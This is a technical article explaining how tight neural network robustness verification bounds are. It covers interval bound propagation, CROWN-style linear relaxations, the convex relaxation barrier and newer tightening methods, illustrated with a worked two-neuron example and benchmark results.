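# How tight neural network verification bounds are, and how they can guide training

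## What does a neural network verifier compute, and what makes its bound loose?

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. Testing cannot show this, since the set is usually infinite and a test run covers only finitely many inputs. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that output one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. The usual question is whether a classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input, such as changes to an image that a person would not notice, cannot alter the predicted label. An input changed slightly in a way that does alter the label is called an adversarial example. A robustness verifier tries to prove that none exists near a given input by computing a bound on the network's worst case. The bound is conservative, often by a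 large margin, and if it is too loose, the verifier will fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is.

### The robustness problem

Let x₀ be an input that the network classifies correctly, and let an adversary change each of its coordinates by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The inputs within this limit form a box around x₀, the input box. The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The label holds while the margin over every rival is positive, so robustness comes down to the sign of

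min m(x) over all x in the input box,

taken for each rival in turn. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states the problem in this form.

Computing the minimum exactly is hard. For networks built from the common ReLU activation (defined below), the problem is NP-complete (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*), and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore compute a number L that is provably no greater than the minimum. If L is positive, the minimum is positive too, which proves the network robust. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of verifiers that work this way. If L is negative, the verifier has not determined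 whether the network is robust. For example, a bound of −1 is compatible with a true minimum of −0.9, in which case an adversarial example exists, or with a true minimum of 3, in which case none does.

A bound is sound if it is never better than the true worst case. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) consider whole verifiers, which may return true, false or unknown. They call a verifier sound if it returns true only when the property is true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property is true. An incomplete verifier may return unknown for a robust network because its bound is loose. In ordinary usage, a "complete verifier" is also sound, and given enough time it either proves the property or produces a counterexample.

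A verifier is called sound if its bounds hold for the network as a function on real numbers, so its certificate covers a deployed network only as far as the deployed network agrees with that function. Deployed networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly.

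### Attacks and the two accuracies

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, whereas a verifier gives a lower bound. The attack searches the input box for an input that the network misclassifies, usually by following the gradient of the loss, and the margin at any input it finds is at least as large as the minimum. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). An input with a negative margin is a counterexample, but a positive margin may only mean that the search missed one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten "eight" on which 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts failed to change the label at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same box then found a version that the network classified as a "two".

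The same bracketing applies to a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a given verifier proves robust within a given time limit. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correctly classified under a given attack. The share on which the network is truly robust lies between the two, and the gap can be very wide. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) used PGD examples to train a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1 the network withstood a strong attack on 98.97% of test images, but its certified accuracy was about zero, so the truly robust share could be almost anywhere between 0 and 98.97%. The certified figure is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds.

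By convention, an image that the verifier can't resolve within its time limit counts against certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, switched to a relaxed version of the problem if the time ran out, and counted any image still unresolved as attackable. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, and a low value may reflect any of them.

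### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the commonly used methods that give sound bounds. It carries one interval per neuron from layer to layer. The networks considered here alternate affine layers with ReLU activations. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, z = Wx + b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

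For an affine layer, write the incoming intervals as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r (half the widths). The outgoing intervals have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because each input may move in whichever direction pushes the sum furthest. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two endpoints of each interval. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

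A network small enough to check by hand shows what this cheapness gives away. It has two inputs, each free to range over [−1, 1] (so x₀ is the origin and ε = 1), two hidden neurons, and the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The formula for the margin depends on which of the two sums are positive. If both are, the ReLU terms add up to 2x₁ and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. If only the first is positive, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5, and by symmetry the same bound holds if only the second is positive. If neither is positive, the margin is 2.5. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, reached along the whole edge x₁ = 1, so the label is safe.

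IBP starts from centre 0 and radius 1 for both inputs. The first affine layer gives each sum centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, and the remaining steps follow from the rules above.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| m(x) | [−1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

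The lower bound is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so IBP cannot prove that the label is safe. An attack cannot settle the question either, because the lowest margin it can reach is 0.5. We can conclude from these two numbers only that the minimum lies between −1.5 and 0.5.

### Forgotten dependence

Every interval in the table is exact until the last row, so the loss must come from how IBP combines them. The first neuron outputs 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the second only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. IBP subtracts both maxima at once, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) uses the same pair of neurons to illustrate interval arithmetic's dependency problem, where two quantities depend on the same variable but the arithmetic lets them vary independently. For example, x − x is always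 0, but for x in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2].

As x₁ and x₂ range over their square, the pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fill another square that stands on one corner. IBP encloses it in an upright square of twice the area. The −1.5 comes from the upright square's corner at (2, 2), which no input can reach. With a single hidden neuron, there is no such corner. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues analyze 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the same inputs, and the IBP interval, [0, 2], is exactly the true range.

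The bound stays loose even without the ReLUs in the two-neuron example. The margin becomes 2.5 − 2x₁, whose minimum is still 0.5, and IBP still returns −1.5. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives the general rule for purely linear networks. With two layers and input radius r, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, whereas IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. Multiplying the weights first lets contributions of opposite sign cancel, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this. In the example, x₂ enters the margin once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel, but IBP counts it twice and computes a radius of 4 instead of 2.

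The last step of the computation can lose precision in the same way. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two hidden neurons, and suppose that the correct class scores 2.5 + h₁ and the rival scores 2h₁ + h₂. The margin is the same as before, but a verifier that bounds the two scores separately and then subtracts gets a lower bound of 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the final affine layer before computing any bounds, which is why the example has a single output.

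### The relaxed nonlinearity

The other source of looseness is the ReLU. How much it matters depends on the neuron. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026)

 and most other work in the field sort neurons by the bounds on their inputs. In the definitions that *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* gives, a neuron is active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. An active ReLU passes its input through unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero. Both are linear functions, and a method that keeps track of linear dependence can carry them without error.

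*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy steering network whose hidden neurons are all active. The network's output ranges from 6 to 16, and the verifier must prove that it stays below 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 22, which is too loose to prove this. Representing the neurons as linear expressions in the inputs gives the exact range.

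An unstable ReLU bends inside its input range, so a bounding method has to replace its graph with a simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation or over-approximation. The relaxation in IBP is a rectangle, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates. For either neuron of the worked example, the rectangle contains every pairing of an input in [−2, 2] with an output in [0, 2], including the impossible pairing of input −2 with output 2. Linear bound propagation, which carries linear functions of earlier layers instead of intervals, keeps much of the dependence that IBP discards, but it must still enclose the bend between straight lines. Any line that lies on or above the ReLU at both −2 and 2 is at least 1 too high at 0. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises such bounds in the proof assistant Lean, attributes the whole relaxation gap to the unstable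 neurons.

Unstable neurons also make exact answers slow to compute. Once the sign of every unstable neuron's input is fixed, the network is an affine function, which is easy to minimise. The worked example needed only a few such cases, but U unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ᵁ. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) attributes the exponential worst case of exact verifiers to this growth. Complete verifiers mostly rely on branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to decide.

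### Growth with depth

Errors accumulate because each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the layer before. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, isolate the effect in networks without ReLUs, whose layers are random orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths). With n neurons per layer, IBP widens the box by a factor of about √(2n/π) at every layer. The smallest box containing the true outputs is wider than the input box by only about that same factor, however many layers there are. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after ten layers the IBP box is roughly a billion times as wide as the input box, while the smallest box is about 8 times as wide.

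Practical networks also start from random weights, and their bounds behave in much the same way. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) calculates that under Xavier initialisation, a common scheme for drawing the starting weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the width of the intervals by ¼√n, which is 45.25 for 32,768 inputs. To measure the consequence, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) computes the loss that IBP bounds imply for untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss was almost two orders of magnitude higher for the convolutional network CNN-7 than for the shallower CNN-5, and the loss for the much deeper PreActResNet18 was several orders of magnitude higher than both.

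In their study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the true output radius divided by the IBP radius, so a value of 1 means the bound is exact. Without its ReLUs, the worked example has a true radius of 2 and an IBP radius of 4, which gives a tightness of 0.5. They prove that for linear networks at initialisation, this ratio falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training changes the ratio because it changes the weights. Gowal and colleagues found that when the training loss contains the IBP bound, the network adapts until that bound is fairly tight.

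## How tight can fast bounds get?

Linear bound propagation reduces both of IBP's sources of looseness, because it tracks dependence and bounds each unstable ReLU with sloping lines instead of a rectangle. The methods in common use relax one neuron at a time and differ mainly in where they draw the lines. They are fast enough for large networks, but there is a limit to how tight they can get, which prevents them from verifying even the worked example. Its true minimum margin is 0.5, but no method that relaxes one neuron at a time can prove a bound above −0.5.

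### The triangle relaxation

Let an unstable neuron have input z and output h = ReLU(z), and suppose that z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0. The smallest convex set that contains the neuron's graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  and  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the triangle's upper line, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). Both hidden neurons of the worked example have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper line gives h ≤ z/2 + 1.

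The triangle has two lower edges, but fast propagation can use only one line above the ReLU and one below it. The lower bound h ≥ αz is sound for any α between 0 and 1, because the line αz never rises above the ReLU. Most of the methods below therefore keep the upper line and drop one or both of the lower edges.

### Backsubstitution

Backsubstitution starts at the output and works towards the input, replacing each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before. For a lower bound on the margin, a neuron with a positive coefficient needs its lower line, and a neuron with a negative coefficient needs its upper line. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the inputs of the two hidden neurons and h₁, h₂ for their outputs. The margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons need the upper line:

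m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2.

The next step inserts the affine layer, which introduces no error:

m ≥ 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the right-hand side is now a linear function of the inputs. The method uses the input box only at this point. Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is 1 higher than IBP's −1.5 but still 1 below the true minimum, and because it is negative, there is still no proof.

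In a deeper network, the same two steps repeat for every layer. The signs need checking each time, because an affine layer mixes the coefficients and a neuron that had a positive weight may end up with a negative coefficient. The final result is a linear function of the input, a·x + b, whose minimum over the input box is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). The absolute values are taken only after the coefficients have been combined and any cancellation has happened. IBP belongs to the same family, as Salman and colleagues point out. It stops the substitution after a single layer and inserts that layer's intervals.

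### Which lines to draw

Of the improvements on IBP, symbolic intervals take the least compute. They keep an exact linear expression for each stable neuron, but they bound each unstable neuron only by constants, 0 ≤ h ≤ u, which discards all information about how it depends on the input. Both hidden neurons in the worked example are unstable, so the bound is −1.5, the same as for IBP.

DeepZ and Fast-Lin, two methods from 2018, use parallel lines. With λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper line, they take

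λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l).

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) lists two other methods that use the same lines under different names. In the worked example, the upper line gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. The lower line is loose at the left end, where it allows h to reach −1 even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Substituting h ≥ z/2 for both neurons gives m ≤ 2.5 − x₁, so the upper bound on the margin is 3.5, whereas IBP gives the true maximum of 2.5. Sloping lines are usually tighter than a rectangle, but they can be looser, as they are here.

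CROWN and DeepPoly keep the upper line and choose the lower one for each neuron. They use h ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u, meaning at least half of the interval is negative, and h ≥ z otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the two lines, which is u(u − l)/2 with h ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with h ≥ z. In the worked example, the rule gives h ≥ 0, which restores the upper bound of 2.5.

Minimizing the area is only a rule of thumb, because the best line depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Suppose a skip connection makes a later neuron compute h₁ − z₁/2, whose true minimum is 0. The lower line h₁ ≥ αz₁ gives a lower bound of −2|α − ½|. Both slopes CROWN can choose, 0 and 1, give −1, while α = ½ gives the exact minimum.

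α-CROWN finds such slopes by optimisation. It treats every α as a parameter between 0 and 1 and adjusts it by gradient steps that raise the final lower bound. Every slope in this range is sound, so the optimisation can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, T steps of optimisation cost T full backward passes, and DeepPoly is the special case with no steps and a slope of 0 or 1. On the worked example, α-CROWN gains nothing over CROWN. The lower bound on the margin uses only upper lines, and those have no free slope.

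The linear program over the full triangles is the tightest method in this group. It minimises the margin subject to all three inequalities for every unstable neuron, without choosing a single lower line. Its bound is at least as tight as α-CROWN's if both start from the same bounds l and u, since every line h ≥ αz lies on or below the triangle's lower edges. But it is no tighter on the worked example, because the values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy every inequality and give a margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

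To compare methods on a real network, Jovanović and colleagues took a normally trained convolutional network for MNIST and plotted the share of images each method could certify at each perturbation radius. They measure tightness by the area under this curve, which is only meaningful for comparing methods on the same network.

| Method | Bounds on an unstable neuron's output | Margin in the worked example | Area under the curve, MNIST network |
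|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | [−1.5, 2.5] | 0.73 |
| Symbolic intervals | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | [−1.5, 2.5] | 1.76 |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l) | [−0.5, 3.5] | 3.00 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or z ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l) | [−0.5, 2.5] | 3.36 |
| α-CROWN | αz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l), α optimised | [−0.5, 2.5] | not measured |
| Linear program | the full triangle | [−0.5, 2.5] | not measured |
| True range | | [0.5, 2.5] | |

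IBP and symbolic intervals treat unstable neurons the same way, so the difference between 0.73 and 1.76 comes entirely from tracking dependence through the rest of the network. Switching to sloping lines adds slightly more than this difference, and the adaptive lower line adds much less. Jovanović and colleagues prove that symbolic intervals certify everything IBP certifies, but for most other pairs of methods the ranking is empirical.

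### The bounds of intermediate layers

All the lines above depend on l and u, so a verifier must bound a neuron's input before it can relax the neuron. This is easy in the first hidden layer, where IBP is exact. In every later layer, the bounds come from relaxations of the earlier layers, and errors in these bounds affect the next set of lines.

Suppose the margin of the worked example were the input of one more ReLU. Its true range is [0.5, 2.5], so this neuron is active and needs no relaxation. CROWN computes the range [−0.5, 2.5], so the neuron must be treated as unstable and relaxed with a triangle of area 0.625. With IBP's range of [−1.5, 2.5], the triangle is three times as large. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same two reasons for tightening intermediate bounds, which are that fewer neurons count as unstable and that those that remain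 have smaller relaxations.

The CROWN-IBP variant takes all intermediate bounds from IBP and runs CROWN only for the last layer. On the MNIST network of Jovanović and colleagues, it scored 2.15, compared with 3.36 for full CROWN. Both methods draw the lines by the same rule, so the whole difference comes from the intermediate bounds.

These bounds also account for most of the computation. A single backward pass is fast, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares its running time to that of an ordinary gradient pass. But a verifier has to run such a pass for every layer, all the way back to the input, so the computation grows with the square of the depth, as Salman and colleagues note. It grows with the cube of the width, because bounding all n neurons of a fully connected layer means carrying n linear functions backwards, and moving them through a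 layer of the same width means multiplying two n × n matrices. For L such layers the total is on the order of L²n³ operations, whereas IBP needs about Ln². Doubling both depth and width therefore multiplies the number of operations by about 32 for CROWN and about 8 for IBP.

Practical tools reduce the computation needed for intermediate bounds. Luna first runs IBP through the whole network, then starts a backward pass from an intermediate layer only if that layer has unstable neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with branch-and-bound, optimises the slopes for intermediate and final bounds together. But once branch-and-bound begins, there are so many subproblems that this takes too much computation. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that existing implementations compute the intermediate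 bounds at the start, keep them fixed, and then optimise only the final layer's bounds.

Solving a linear program for every intermediate bound takes far more computation. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons and ten test images would require about 100,000 linear programs, which would take around 11 days on one machine at ten seconds each. Each program also takes longer in wider and deeper networks, and within a network the programs for the last layers take the longest.

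### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many such methods. Salman and colleagues showed that better lines can bring the bounds only so close to the true values, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier.

Their framework covers any method that replaces each nonlinear layer with a convex set and then bounds the margin over the resulting relaxation. Researchers had taken two approaches to this problem. The primal approach minimises the margin directly over the relaxed sets. The dual approach multiplies the violation of each equation linking one layer to the next by a chosen multiplier, adds these terms to the margin, and minimises the total. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, so the task is to find the multipliers that give the highest one.

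Salman and colleagues proved that, for given intermediate bounds, the best primal bound and the best dual bound are equal. A second theorem shows that dual methods can't do better by starting from the exact ReLU equations instead of their relaxations, although one such method, published in 2018, had looked as if it might. The best bound they can reach is the one from the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, which for a ReLU network is the linear program over the triangles. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh activations, and for max pooling if the pooling windows do not overlap.

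The worked example is a minimal case of the barrier. Its intermediate bounds are exact and the linear program returns −0.5, so no choice of lines or dual variables can raise the bound further, even though the true minimum is 0.5. A tighter bound requires a method outside this framework, such as one that relaxes several neurons together, uses semidefinite programming or splits the problem into cases.

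Salman and colleagues ran a large experiment to measure how much the barrier limits tightness in practice, which a theorem of this kind doesn't show. They computed the best bound in the framework for a range of ReLU networks, using linear programs for the intermediate layers as well as the last one. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with those from a PGD attack, an exact solver with a one-hour limit, and a quickly computed bound that uses the parallel lines of Fast-Lin.

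Part of the experiment bounds the robust error, the share of test images that an adversary could make the network misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound and a verifier gives an upper bound. The rows below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Best linear program (upper bound) | Cheap bound (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
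| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| With a relaxed bound in the loss | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The other part measured the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest perturbation radius at which an adversarial example exists. An attack gives an upper bound on this radius, and a verifier gives a lower bound. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, even when the verifier used the best linear program. Salman and colleagues concluded that better relaxations of single layers would not close the gap.

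That conclusion holds up, but they understate the improvement by calling it insignificant. In the first two rows of the table, the linear program removes between a third and a half of the error that the faster bound wrongly adds. α-CROWN, whose slopes include the parallel choice, can achieve part of this gain with a fraction of the computation. Most of the excess remains, and weak attacks don't explain it, because in the first row the exact solver proves that the robust error is at most 13.48%, while the linear program still reports 26.41%.

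The distortion figures are weaker evidence. They come from ten images per dataset, and the search for the best certified radius was accurate only to within 5% of the fast bound. They also compare the verifier with an attack instead of an exact answer, so the ratio of 1.5 to 5 may be partly due to adversarial examples that the attack missed.

The results support the point about intermediate bounds. For an adversarially trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons each, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.0208. Solving the linear program for the last layer alone raised this to 0.0220, and solving it for the intermediate layers too raised it to 0.0285. In an adversarially trained network with only two hidden layers, solving it for the intermediate layers too gave no improvement that the search could detect. For the deep network, the attack found adversarial examples at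 an average radius of 0.129, still about 4.5 times the best certified value.

How much the barrier limits a network's bounds depends on how the network was trained. On MNIST, networks trained with a relaxed bound in the loss had ratios below 1.5, and their certified error can be close to the exact error, as in the last row of the table. This training had no such advantage on CIFAR-10. For a small convolutional network trained this way, the best certified radius was a median of 43% smaller than the radius the attack found, compared with 25% for the same architecture with adversarial training.

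The experiment used small networks and the verifiers of 2019, so its figures are a poor guide to current tools, which rarely rely on a single relaxation. The theorem is still relevant. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) takes the barrier as the limit on methods that treat each neuron separately, and proposes joint bounds for a small selection of neurons as a way around it.

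### Keeping the shape of the reachable set

If the lines are already as good as they can be, the remaining looseness must come from the set on which they have to hold. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of loss. Geometric loss arises when a verifier encloses the possible inputs of a layer's neurons in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear bounds are not the best ones for that set. They show that α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because over a box of neuron inputs its best slopes give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of ReLUs.

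In the worked example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a tilted square. α-CROWN's lines have to hold on the whole upright square around it, so they must allow for the unreachable corner (2, 2).

Affine-image propagation keeps the tilted shape. It represents a layer's neuron inputs as Wx + b, with x in the set already computed for the previous layer, and looks for a linear bound that holds for all inputs of this form. This description of the inputs is exact in the first layer. In later layers, its only error comes from the set computed for the previous layer.

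The effect on the worked example is easy to check. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the margin equals

m = 2.5 − x₁ − (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

For every input in the box, z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 4, so |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2√2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 1 − √2, or about 0.09, which is positive, so the label is safe. The formula that Chiu and colleagues derive for input boxes gives the same bound when its parameters are well chosen. The bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.5 because it uses only the limit on the sum of squares, which allows every point in a disc around the tilted square.

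Finding the best linear bound over an affine image requires solving a semidefinite program with a large dense matrix, which would be far too slow to do at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace the matrix condition with a simpler one that implies it: after rescaling, each diagonal entry must outweigh the other entries in its row. The resulting bound is somewhat looser but still sound. In convolutional layers, most of the matrix entries are zero, which a GPU implementation can exploit. The rest of the computation is ordinary backsubstitution, with slopes and offsets optimised by gradient steps.

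In their experiments, the adversary may change the whole image by at most a given Euclidean distance, so the allowed inputs form a ball instead of a box. The table gives certified accuracy and average time per image for four of the networks, along with an upper limit on the truly robust share of images, obtained by attacking each network. SDP-CROWN, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, encloses each layer's inputs in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

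| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | β-CROWN | Attack's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 29.5% (108.8 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 2.5% (147.5 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 24% (104.6 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 12.5% (122.2 s) | 63.5% |

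These gains are large for a method that takes at most about ten times as long as α-CROWN. On all four networks, it also certifies more images than β-CROWN in a fraction of the time. The gains were smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN, on networks trained so that their outputs change slowly with the input. On these networks, the older ellipsoids already fit well.

The choice of a ball matters a great deal here because the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. This puts methods that work with boxes at a severe disadvantage. Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as highly effective when the input set is a box. They prove that their method extends to that case but report no experiments on it, and their implementation handles only ReLU networks. Their result shows that geometric loss can dominate and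 that fast propagation can avoid much of it. It is still unknown how much this can help on real networks when the input set is a box.

### Clipping the domain

*Clip-and-Verify* also tightens the bounds on neuron inputs, but it does so by shrinking the region that still needs checking. A backward pass produces a linear function of the input that bounds the margin from below. Most verifiers use only the minimum of this function, while *Clip-and-Verify* also uses the function to rule out inputs. In the worked example, the function is 0.5 − x₁, which is positive whenever x₁ is below 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the box.

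On what remains, both hidden neurons have inputs in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. Their upper line becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and backsubstitution gives

m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8 − 0.8(z₁ + z₂) = 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1.

No input in the box changes the label, and proving this took only two rounds of the same triangle lines. The barrier does not rule this out, because it applies to a single relaxation over the whole input box, while the new intermediate bounds hold only on the part of the box where a counterexample could still exist.

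One round of clipping is seldom enough on real networks, and *Clip-and-Verify* applies it inside branch-and-bound, where each subproblem yields such linear constraints without extra computation. α,β-CROWN's developers added it to their verifier for the 2025 competition and report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable. The verifier's core is still linear bound propagation with optimised slopes, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). For smaller networks, it passes the intermediate bounds from α-CROWN to an exact mixed-integer solver.

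## What do tighter bounds cost, and how much do they add?

The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that bound each ReLU as a function of one number, its weighted input. Verifiers can overcome this barrier by using all of a neuron's inputs, bounding several neurons together, solving semidefinite programs or splitting the problem into cases. These methods can all prove more than the triangle relaxation, but they usually need more computation. None makes verification easy in general, because computing the exact minimum is hard in the worst case.

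### Hardness

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the proof translates 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

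A ReLU can encode a clause if true is written as 1 and false as 0. The clause above fails only when a = b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in every other. Adding one such ReLU per clause counts the failed clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some assignment makes the sum zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a benchmark of 100 random formulas turned into networks with one hidden layer. That layer has one ReLU per clause and two more per variable to help rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

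Approximate answers are also hard to compute. In 2018, Weng and colleagues studied the minimum ℓ₁ adversarial distortion, the smallest total change to the input, summed over all coordinates, that alters the label. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every ReLU network, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.1. Because the theorem is about ℓ₁ distortion, it does not directly cover the input boxes used here.

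Both results are about the worst case. Unless P = NP, they rule out a fast method that is tight on every network, but a network trained on real data may be much easier to bound than one built to encode a formula. How much a tighter bound adds on trained networks has to be measured experimentally.

### All the inputs of one neuron

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they describe it in terms of its individual inputs instead of their weighted sum. Given an interval for each input, they derive the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and output. For the first neuron of the worked example, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), this set has two upper bounds:

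h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁  and  h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

Both are sound because neither input can exceed 1 or fall below −1. Their average is the triangle's upper line, h₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the pair is tighter than the triangle. The second neuron has the bounds h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Using the bound with x₂ for each neuron gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (1 + x₂) − (1 − x₂) = 0.5,

which is the exact minimum. The limit of −0.5 found earlier therefore holds only for methods that relax each ReLU in terms of its weighted sum alone.

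The difficulty is the number of inequalities. A neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d upper bounds and, in the worst case, ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d. The worst case is 1,260 for ten weights and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. No verifier could list that many, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the inequality that a given point violates most in time proportional to d.

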